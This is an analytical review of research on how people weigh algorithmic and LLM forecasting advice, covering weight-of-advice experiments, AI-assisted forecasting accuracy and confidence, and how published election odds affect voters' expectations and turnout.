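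Participants were probably more willing to use the algorithm because they read that it was a sophisticated model built by experienced transportation analysts, and because they saw no errors from it. Even so, the gap between 88% and 66% shows why experiments that make people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own can exaggerate distrust of algorithms. Some people who reject the algorithm would have rejected a human adviser too. In experiments with human advisers, people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards the adviser's estimate, although moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

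People can also prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues told 671 people exactly where their advice came from: either one randomly chosen earlier participant or an algorithm that used the estimates of 314. The average weights were 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm. The best weights were about 0.5 and 1, so people fell short by 0.26 with the person and by 0.66 with the algorithm. (The paper at one point prints these two shortfalls as if they were the weights, which makes people look much more willing to follow the algorithm than they were.)

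The participants in this experiment showed both algorithm appreciation and under-reliance. Labeling the advice as an algorithm's led them to move their estimates toward it by an extra tenth of the distance, but the difference in accuracy justified an extra half.

### Professionals and skilled forecasters

In their last numbered experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly as government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probabilities of three events. The advice on the events came from a forecasting tournament, and participants read that it was either an algorithm's estimate or the average of the tournament forecasters' estimates.

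| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 0.77 |
| The United Kingdom formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |

Members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm than to the human forecasters. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the weight of 0.30 that is common in research on advice. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate.

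That conclusion is shaky because the advice was poor. Copying all three forecasts would have produced an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. On the cyber question, the advice was badly wrong, and anyone whose initial forecast was above 12% did best to ignore it. The benefit of using the advice must therefore have come mainly from the other two questions. On one of these, Tesla missed the threshold by only 3,770 cars. If it had delivered a few thousand more in December, ignoring the advice might have looked like the better choice.

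The finding that professionals discount advice is more solid because it doesn't depend on how three events turned out. They may have been right to discount advice on world affairs, where they could have known things that the tournament's forecasters did not. But the tasks also included a photograph and a question about car deliveries, so inside knowledge can't justify discounting all the advice.

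"Expert" is also a loose description of this group. Asked how often they made forecasts at work, they answered 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), compared with 2.3 for the public. Nobody had tested whether they were good at forecasting. Abeliuk and colleagues did measure skill, and found that better forecasters gave a machine more weight.

### Measuring weight without a first estimate

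Abeliuk and colleagues studied a forecasting tournament that ran for seven to eight months on SAGE, a platform that combines human and machine forecasts of world events. Unpaid volunteers answered questions such as what the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar would be on a given day. Everyone saw a chart of past values. The researchers randomly chose one of two groups to also see a statistical model's forecast, drawn on the same chart with an uncertainty band.

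 The control group, also made up at random, saw only the chart.

SAGE did not ask people for an estimate before showing them the model, so the usual weight-of-advice formula was no use. Abeliuk and colleagues used the control group's forecasts to stand in for what the other group would have thought without the model. They assumed that each forecast y was a mixture of the person's own view x and the model's forecast m:

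$$y = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)m$$

Here α is the weight on one's own view, so 1 − α corresponds to the weight of advice. Suppose the control group gives an event a 40% chance on average, the model's forecast is 70%, and the people who see that forecast give the event 44% on average. They have moved 4 of a possible 30 points toward the model's forecast, so α is about 0.87.

The researchers estimated α separately for each question and period, and the average was 0.86. People therefore gave the model a weight of only 0.14. The spread of the forecasts offers a rough check. If everyone mixes in the same model forecast, differences between people should shrink, and their variance should fall by a factor of α². The average variance was 0.073 in one group and 0.052 in the other, which implies an α of about 0.84. (The paper's symbols seem to swap the two groups, but the method only makes sense if the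 smaller variance belongs to the people who saw the model.)

Abeliuk and colleagues measured forecasters' skill on 126 other questions that had no machine forecast. In their main regression, the more accurate half of the forecasters gave the models a weight of about 0.15, and the less accurate half gave them about 0.07. The better forecasters also gave more weight to a model when it was outperforming the control group. Among weaker forecasters, this tendency was too small to distinguish from chance.

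People gave a model about 0.06 more weight when its forecast agreed with the group's, meaning that it leaned the same way at least as strongly. For example, if the group thought an event 70% likely, a model forecast of 80% counted as agreement. The effect was larger among weaker forecasters. The researchers call this confirmation bias, and their simulations suggest that it did little harm overall and that most of the harm came from poor models.

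Forecasters gave the models slightly more weight when the models' past scores were better. This is a more sensible reaction than the one in the 2015 experiments. All the factors in the regression together explained less than a fifth of the variation in α.

A weight of 0.14 is low, but Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that people were right to rely mostly on themselves unless they had strong reason to think the model was better. The models extended past trends and were sometimes less accurate than the people using them. They also used the same history that people could see on the chart, so they added little new information. Abeliuk and colleagues estimate that trusting all the models more would have reduced accuracy on questions with bad models by more than it improved accuracy on questions with good ones.

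Today's best AI forecasters give people that reason far more often, so the SAGE result can't show how people would treat them. Abeliuk and colleagues warn against applying it where models perform differently. The method also can't separate distrust of the model from self-confidence, since both produce an α near 1.

### What people say and what they do

People's stated preferences are a poor guide to how they use forecasts. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people which kind of adviser they preferred for forecasts of world events. People preferred humans on politics and algorithms on economics. In a second study, they preferred a combination of human and algorithm on both subjects.

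These preferences had no effect on how persuasive the advice was. When deciding whether to revise a forecast, people responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them. A person who says that computers don't understand politics may therefore be as likely to move towards a computer's election forecast as towards a pundit's.

The investor experiments show a similar mismatch between stated trust and behaviour. Women rated their trust in AI, relative to Goldman Sachs, at 3.8 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint, yet they moved further towards AI forecasts than men did. Democrats and people who did well on a short quiz about AI also responded more to the AI forecasts. The researchers divided the same sample in several ways, so other experiments should confirm these group differences before anyone relies on them.

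The subject of a forecast affects which adviser people say they want, but there is less evidence that it affects how much weight they give the advice. Tse and colleagues cite work by Castelo and others in which people relied on algorithms more for tasks that seemed objective than for tasks that seemed to need emotional understanding. Yet Logg and colleagues' participants gave extra weight to an algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction. We would learn little about which adviser people want, or how much weight they give its advice, from a survey that asks whether they trust AI on politics.

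### When people have their own AI

Many people can now check professional advice against their own AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* studies this with an online game in which 69 people on a university course played a city manager. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice, and forecast again. The advice was labelled as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had chosen all the numbers in advance, so no real AI system or expert took part.

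| Stated source | Weight from all rounds pooled (95% confidence interval) | Average of the participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The experiment gives no good evidence that people favour any of the three labels. The pooled weights are highest for the city's AI, but averaging by participant reverses the order. The intervals overlap widely, and none of the differences between the participants' averages is statistically significant. Each source also came with different tasks, in a fixed order.

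The two columns differ so much because the pooled calculation counts each round in proportion to the squared distance between the first forecast and the advice. A round in which someone starts 100 units away counts 100 times as much as one in which they start 10 units away. The pooled weights are higher because people moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when they started far from it. The SAGE forecasters did the same on average. Two readers, one shown only the weight of 0.65 and the other only the weight of 0.38, could draw opposite conclusions about the same 69 people.

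When participants saw advice from both AI systems, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. They had also given their own forecast about 0.35 when the enterprise AI was the only adviser. Adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the weight people gave the enterprise AI without changing how much they relied on themselves, but this comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

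These weights apply only to people who have seen the advice, and many never do. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 30% with a ten-character code. When the researchers cut the time to eight seconds, the figure fell to 20%, although people tried almost as often. Across all ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice and three saw it every time. An average weight would not distinguish people who ignore a forecast from people who never see it.

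An adviser who knows these habits can exploit them. If the right answer is 500 and the adviser expects the personal AI to say 540, the adviser can say 460, so that someone who splits the difference arrives at 500. The researchers tried this without telling participants. The average error was 24.9 with the distorted advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance (its 95% confidence interval ran from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher).

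Distorting the advice doesn't fully work because people also keep some weight on their own first forecast. Someone who started at 600 and used the weights above would finish at about 531, compared with 546 if the adviser had simply said 500. The researchers could also use the correct answer to construct the distorted advice, but a real forecaster doesn't have it. Anyone who never consulted the personal AI would be left with a number that the adviser knew was wrong.

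### Advice that can answer questions

In nearly all these experiments, the advice was a number or a line on a chart. Participants couldn't ask how the machine had reached its forecast or tell it about something it had missed. In the city-manager game, they saw only the personal AI's name above a number. The investor experiment presented ChatGPT's forecast the same way, but added a sentence about the economy.

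The investor study tested whether giving people more information changes the effect of the forecast's source. Some participants received an earnings estimate and charts along with the forecast, but this did not change how the AI label affected people's responses.

Discussing a forecast with an LLM changes how it is presented much more than adding a chart does. People can get reasons, sources and replies to their objections, any of which might lead them to give the forecast more weight. The conversation might also help them notice a weak argument and give the forecast less weight. To find out which happens, researchers would need to present the same forecasts both as bare numbers and in conversation, and include some bad ones. If conversation raised the weight on good and bad forecasts equally, it would reduce under-reliance on the good ones and worsen over-reliance on the bad ones.

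## Do people forecast better or worse with AI help?

Few experiments have measured how accurately people forecast after talking to an LLM, and their results conflict. In the largest, people with a strong LLM made smaller errors than people with a weak one. In another, executives' forecasts of a share price became less accurate after they consulted ChatGPT. In a third, people with an LLM did slightly better on average than people without one, but much worse than the LLMs did alone. People often became more confident after using an LLM, even when their forecasts had not improved. Most of the models in these experiments are now badly out of date.

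### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the ruble's exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. Everyone had to send at least one message to an LLM in a chat window, and could then use it as much as they liked.

Two of the three groups talked to GPT-4-Turbo, which was among the strongest models when the experiment took place in November 2023. The researchers instructed one group's model to forecast as superforecasters do, starting from how similar cases had turned out, weighing the arguments on each side and giving a range. They instructed the other group's model to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group talked to DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, which they instructed not to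 forecast.

The researchers also had both GPT-4-Turbo assistants forecast on their own. The table shows the assistants' errors, followed by the average error of the people in each group. To make the six questions comparable, the researchers divided people's errors on each question by the spread of the control group's errors.

| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone | People with the weak LLM | People with the superforecasting assistant | People with the overconfident assistant |
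|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in a day | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average of all six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
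| Average without the hash rate | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, people's errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant than with the weak LLM, and 28% smaller with the overconfident assistant. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. It is odd that people did no worse with the overconfident assistant, since its own forecasts were worse on every question.

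The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the network's computing speed, explains much of this odd result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. A bitcoin then cost about $40,000, while the hash rate was in the hundreds of millions in the question's unit. The overconfident assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, which gave it an advantage on a question where people guessed far too low. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided on this analysis only after seeing the data, and they say the comparison between the assistants needs replication.

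People also made too little use of good advice on the hash-rate question. The superforecasting assistant's estimate was about half the true value, far closer than a price in dollars, but people who had this assistant did no better than those with the weak LLM. Many of them probably never asked it for a number or didn't believe the one they got.

The experiment had no group without an LLM, so the 24% and 28% are gains over people using a weak chatbot. The researchers chose this control so that all three groups would spend similar effort on the questions. They acknowledge that people might have forecast better without an LLM, though they think this unlikely. The control model was weaker and was also instructed not to forecast, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

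### Why the overconfident assistant helped

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself may have helped, because discussing numbers and uncertainty with a model might make people think harder even if the model's numbers are poor. The experiment didn't test this, and I find a simpler explanation more convincing. Many people had little idea how large the answers should be, and they could learn this even from a bad forecast.

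Someone whose own guess at the number of commercial flights in a day is a tenth or ten times the real number would gain a lot from a forecast that is 46% too high. Wild guesses were evidently common, since the groups' results on some questions differed by a factor of up to a thousand before the researchers trimmed the extreme answers.

The researchers' analysis of medians, which wild guesses hardly affect, supports this explanation. Without the hash-rate question, the median error averaged 0.15 with the weak LLM, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant thus had a lower mean error than the weak LLM (0.47 against 0.67) but nearly twice the median error. It seems to have prevented wild guesses but made otherwise reasonable forecasts worse.

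The ruble question fits the same pattern. Anyone can look up an exchange rate, so people needed less help with the size of the answer. The overconfident assistant's forecast was 70% too high, and its users did worse than the control group, although the gap could be due to chance.

Having the overconfident assistant reduced the average error, but anyone who was roughly right and then moved towards its forecast was over-relying on it. A lower average error therefore can't show that people rely on an LLM to the right degree. The researchers also collected no first estimates, so we can't calculate how far people moved towards the assistant's forecast (the weight of advice).

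The researchers found no sign that the assistants helped weak forecasters more than strong ones. But they sorted people by skill using only a few short questions, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

These results are a poor guide to what a current LLM would do. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, seven months before people made their forecasts, and in the experiment it had no internet access to look up the current exchange rate or the news. Current AI forecasters look up both, so their advice should be much better, but how people treat bad advice still matters.

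### One share, one month

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe a less encouraging experiment in a Harvard Business Review article, *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. About 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price a month later. The researchers randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT on their own or to talk to one another in small groups, and everyone then made a second forecast.

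*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revisions had improved their accuracy.

The accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's share price happened to move. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $130 (an invented figure), the ChatGPT users would have averaged $135.11 after consultation and the discussion groups $127.80.

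| Price a month later | Error of the shared starting forecast | Error after ChatGPT | Error after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $10.00 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $140 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

If Nvidia's share price falls to $120, ChatGPT seems to have harmed people's judgement and discussion seems to have improved it. If the price rises to $140, the opposite seems true, even though people received the same advice and reasoned the same way in both cases. The price often rises or falls by more than $10 in a month.

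With more executives, even 3,000, the researchers would know the average revision more precisely, but they would still have only one share price to compare it with. To show that ChatGPT makes people worse at forecasting prices, they would need forecasts of many shares over many months, including months when prices rose.

The change in optimism is better evidence, because the researchers observed it directly and it doesn't depend on the later price. But it concerns only one company, whose share price had been rising steeply, and a version of ChatGPT without live market data. Çelebi lists extrapolation among the likely causes, meaning that ChatGPT may have projected the earlier rise forward.

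In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), GPT-4's forecasts of the next month's return averaged 2.2% across 9,959 cases. That compounds to about 30% a year, far more than shares usually earn. But GPT-4 gave much more realistic ranges of possible returns than company executives did. In the surveys that the paper uses for comparison, executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but only 36% of the ranges did. An executive who takes both the forecast and the range from an LLM might therefore become too optimistic about returns but more realistic about their uncertainty.

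The evidence that ChatGPT made the executives overconfident is indirect. After consulting it, they more often gave forecasts with decimals, such as $135.42 instead of $135. The researchers treat this as a sign of overconfidence, but an executive could have copied a figure that ChatGPT gave to the cent. A better test would have been to ask for a range and check how often the price fell inside it, though that would also require forecasts of more than one price.

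### The Berkeley teams

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with many more questions. In Berkeley, California, 78 people worked in 26 teams of three, 14 with an LLM and 12 without. The study used 30 questions from live Polymarket contracts that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and each team answered ten of them, drawn at random. Team members worked together, but each entered a separate forecast.

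Ming then sorted the people who had an LLM by how they used it. "Automators" adopted its answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Forecaster | People | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without an LLM | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
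| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| The four LLMs alone, on average | | 5.5 | |
| Polymarket's price | | 3.5 | |

The Validators scored 31.7, worse than the 25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Someone who forecast only 10% or 90% would have to be on the wrong side 38% of the time to score that badly. Ming's notes suggest that the Validators used the LLM to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. If so, the LLM may have made them more certain of bad guesses.

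Ming did not assign people to a style, so the differences between styles may come from the people who adopted them. The results therefore don't show that everyone should work like a Cyborg. Cyborgs scored higher than the other LLM users on curiosity, intellectual humility, perspective-taking and reasoning tests. Among people without an LLM, higher scores on all of these went with better forecasts, so the Cyborgs would probably have done well without any AI.

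The nine people in each of the two small groups may not be independent cases, because teammates discussed the same ten questions and nine people could come from as few as three teams. Easy questions or one very good member on a single team could improve the results of a third of the group. Ming presents the comparison of styles as descriptive and plans a larger study that will try to assign the styles.

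People chose their own style of using the LLM, which complicates comparisons between styles. Comparing everyone who had an LLM with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. Weighting the three styles by the number of people in each gives LLM users an average score of 13.6, compared with 14.7 for people without an LLM (lower is better). The difference is small, and the nine Validators account for half of the LLM users' total error. If all the LLM users had copied their model's forecasts, they would have scored about 5.5, so on average they relied on it too little or on the wrong occasions.

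Some of the figures are puzzling. The worst of the four LLMs scored 7.1 alone, so people who copied an LLM's answers should have scored better than the Automators' 10.4. The Automators may have asked poor questions, or Ming's label may not describe them well. Scores in the group without an LLM are also surprisingly similar. The group's narrow confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about one point, but luck in which ten questions each person drew would normally spread the scores much more widely. Ming also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. I would want the data checked before relying on the exact figures.

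Ming says that the Cyborgs matched or exceeded the market. Their score was slightly worse than the market's, 3.8 against 3.5, so the result supports a match at most. It isn't clear how they achieved it. The notes describe Cyborgs asking what the market might be missing, which suggests that at least some of them had its price in mind. Ming also did not fix when people forecast relative to the state of the market, and a later forecast can draw on more news.

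It is still unclear whether a person can improve on a good LLM's forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared human and LLM forecasts of how new ventures would do, found no benefit from averaging people's judgements with the best model's. But the people and the models worked separately, so the study can't show how well they would have forecast in conversation with each other. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with LLMs to chess, where they say a person could improve a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004 but not afterwards. If forecasting follows the same pattern, people will soon do best by copying the model, except where they have information that it lacks.

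### Can people tell good advice from bad?

People could safely use an unreliable adviser if they noticed when its advice was poor. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people notice, using 64 participants at a university. Each participant played an investor, such as a cautious one who wants steady dividends. An LLM asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, one at a time. The participant then ranked the shares and rated the adviser.

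A financial expert had already scored how well each share suited each investor. The researchers measured how closely the participants' rankings agreed with the expert's, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The experiment tested how well participants judged which shares suited an investor, not whether anyone can predict share prices.

| Adviser | Agreement with the expert | Rating for overall satisfaction (out of 7) | Willingness to use it (out of 7) |
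|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the investor's preferences | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Knew the preferences it had collected | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Knew them, with a conscientious manner | 0.26 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Knew them, with an extroverted manner | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

One group of participants compared the advisers in the first two rows, and a separate group compared the other two. The first group rated their advisers about equally on six of seven measures, but said the better-informed one provided more of the financial knowledge they needed. The first comparison included only 29 people, so it could have missed moderate differences in the ratings.

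In the second comparison, people were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to it. This adviser used more positive language and fewer words expressing uncertainty, and it tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The evidence that people liked it is stronger than the evidence that its advice was worse. Takayanagi and colleagues report a significance test for people's ratings of the two advisers but not for the difference in agreement with the expert (0.26 versus 0.12), which comes from 31 people ranking four shares each.

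Agreement with the expert was 0.48 when the better-informed adviser had understood the investor's preferences, but −0.23 when it had misunderstood most of them. The researchers conclude that an LLM with wrong information leads people towards the wrong shares. That may be true, but some of the misunderstandings began with the participants, such as those who confused growth shares with value shares. People who made that mistake would probably have ranked the shares badly with any adviser.

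The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even for its time. A current LLM would probably misunderstand fewer investors, but it is less clear whether its users would be better at noticing the remaining mistakes. The participants lacked the knowledge to judge the advice, and a better model with the same cheerful manner wouldn't give them that knowledge.

### Accuracy, confidence and the model's mistakes

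An LLM can improve a person's answers on average while making some of them worse, and it can make the person more confident than the improvement justifies. These effects can occur together in the same person, so it helps to measure them separately.

Whether an LLM improves people's answers on average depends on how often it is right and how readily they follow it. Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton business school, let people consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of the problems right alone, 71% when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong.

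If the chatbot is right on a share a of the problems, people with access to it should get roughly 71a + 31(1 − a) per cent right, assuming they follow a good chatbot and a bad one equally readily. That is more than 46% whenever a is above 0.375. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would get 67% right, a gain of 21 points, even though they would lose 15 points on the tenth of the problems where it is wrong. A study would mislead readers if it reported only the 31%, which makes the chatbot look harmful, or only the 71%, which hides the damage it does when it is wrong.

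Confidence is harder to assess, because good advice should make people more confident. The problem arises when their confidence rises more than their accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people's accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw an AI system's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't, so the added confidence was unearned. Their accuracy was still well below the AI's own, which was about 76%, so they were using its answers too little.

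*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had used a highly confident system stayed more confident after it was removed. An AI forecaster that gives a 95% probability where 80% would be right may therefore leave its users overconfident in later forecasts they make without it.

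Conversation with an LLM seems to raise people's confidence especially where they know little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers assigned LLMs answers to argue for, some of which were false. People adopted the assigned answer 79% of the time. On the questions chosen because people were unsure of them, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. LLMs aren't normally told which answer to argue for, so the experiment shows how persuasive they can be but doesn't measure how often they mislead people in ordinary use.

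LLMs don't always make overconfidence worse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people who said they were completely certain scored about 45% with an LLM and 35% without one. Both groups were extremely overconfident, but the LLM users' confidence was somewhat closer to their accuracy. There is no comparable result yet for forecasting. Getting one would require people to give probabilities for many events with and without an LLM.

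AI help can do a lot of harm on questions the model gets wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose questions because an AI model got them wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and people could always decline to answer.

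IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. People with AI were nearly twice as confident, despite being less accurate. When the researchers paid for correct answers and charged for wrong ones, people followed the AI less and admitted ignorance more often, but still much less often than people without AI.

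Because of how the questions were chosen, these figures measure how much people lose when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Film trivia also differs from forecasting, where people can express doubt with a probability near 50% or near the base rate. Suppose someone who would have said 50% accepts an LLM's forecast of 90%. Their Brier score improves by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens by 0.56 if it doesn't, so accepting the forecast improves their score on average if such events happen more than 70% of the time. An LLM can therefore be quite overconfident and still improve the forecasts of someone who knows nothing about the subject. Someone who already had good reason to say 75% has much less to gain, and accepting the LLM's forecast improves their score on average only if such events happen more than 82.5% of the time.

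## What do published election forecasts do to voters?

Published odds make people more certain that the leading candidate will win, and lead some to expect a landslide. When people played a voting game for money, they voted less often as the odds moved away from even. Nobody knows whether forecasts reduce turnout in real elections. The field experiments have mostly tested polls and messages about close races, and their results conflict.

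### How a small lead becomes high odds

A poll-based model gives two percentages that are easy to confuse: the share of the vote a candidate can expect and the chance that the candidate will win. In a two-candidate race where the popular vote decides the winner and polling errors follow a bell curve, the second follows from the first:

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-50}{s}\right)$$

Here m is the expected vote share in per cent, s is the standard deviation of the forecast's errors in percentage points, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. If a candidate's expected share is 52% and s is 2 points, she is forecast to finish one standard deviation above 50%, so her chance of winning is Φ(1), or 84%. She loses only if her vote falls more than two points short of the forecast, which happens 16% of the time.

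| Expected vote share | Chance of winning, error spread 1 point | Error spread 2 points | Error spread 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 53% | 99.9% | 93% | 77% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

*Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) points out that small shifts in support change a candidate's chance of winning most when the race is close. If the forecast vote share has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, one extra point of support raises a tied candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 69%, but adds less than one point to the chance of a candidate already forecast to get 55% of the vote.

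The odds also depend heavily on the spread of polling error, which forecasters must estimate. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, cite research that put the total error of polls at about twice the sampling error many pollsters report. A forecaster who used a spread of 2 points when the right figure was 4 would give a candidate projected to get 53% of the vote a 93% chance of winning instead of 77%. Westwood and his colleagues blame this kind of mistake for the 2016 forecasts that put Hillary Clinton's chances above 90%.

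### What readers make of the odds

Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared most of the participant's views. Some people saw that candidate's expected vote share, some saw the chance of winning, and others saw both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the matching chances of winning from 13% to 87%. Everyone then estimated both numbers.

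| Average estimate | People who saw "55% of the vote" | People who saw "87% chance of winning" | Figure that matches the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's vote share | 56.5% | 64.6% | 55% |
| Candidate's chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% | 87% |

People who saw the odds expected a much bigger victory. Across all the forecasts, they were also 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, about who would win, and this effect was stronger when their own candidate was ahead.

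Some people mistook the odds for a vote share. Among those who saw only the odds, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of the odds. If the same proportion answered 87% in the case above, everyone else must have expected about 62% on average. This confusion would then explain only about two of the eight points between the groups. The other readers seem to have known that the two numbers differ but still guessed too large a margin.

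Hiding the odds causes the opposite error. People who saw only the vote share thought that an 87% favourite had about a 60% chance. Even those who had just read "87%" put it at 70%, so they gave the forecast too little weight as a statement about who would win, while drawing too much from it about the margin. (They may have had a reason to discount it, since forecasters had been overconfident in 2016.)

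The two displays didn't give quite the same information. Half of the people who saw a vote share without odds also saw a margin of error of 2 points, which describes the uncertainty in an average of simulated polls. The researchers calculated the odds from the spread between individual polls, which is much larger. Someone who took "55%, plus or minus 2" literally should have been almost sure the candidate would win. But showing the margin didn't change people's answers, so the mismatch probably had little effect on the results.

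### A game in which voting costs money

About 93% of people surveyed said they intended to vote, whichever forecast they saw, but people can say this without giving anything up. Westwood and colleagues therefore built a game. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned each to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and, according to the instructions, improved the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw each team's expected vote share and chance of winning, both of which the researchers had drawn at random.

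Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the odds were 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when they were 40 points away (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). There was no sign that likely winners and likely losers reacted differently.

The expected vote share had no detectable effect on voting, but it varied only between 40% and 60%. Voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points for each point of win probability and by 0.13 for each point of vote share, although the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect per point may therefore be similar, and win probabilities may discourage voting more mainly because they move much further from 50%.

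Players who stopped voting usually saved money. A vote cost $1 and winning instead of losing was worth $4, so voting paid off only if the vote had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the result, which requires an almost exact tie. Most players didn't calculate this and seem to have asked only whether their vote might plausibly matter. In a follow-up, changing the stated group size from about 32 to about 512 made no difference, even though one vote matters far less in the larger group.

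The standard account of turnout shows what the game leaves out. In a 1968 model by Riker and Ordeshook, a person votes if

$$P \times B + D > C$$

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast works mainly through P. The game gave people little reason to feel a civic duty, but in a national election duty may be the main reason many people vote. That would make real voters less responsive than the players, though strong feelings about a real candidate might work the other way.

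### The 2016 forecasts

The New York Times' final forecast gave Clinton an 85% chance of beating Donald Trump, and FiveThirtyEight, a site that publishes poll-based forecasts, gave her 71.4%, according to iMediaEthics. Other forecasts went as high as 99%. After she lost, Clinton said people had apologised to her for not voting because they hadn't thought she needed them.

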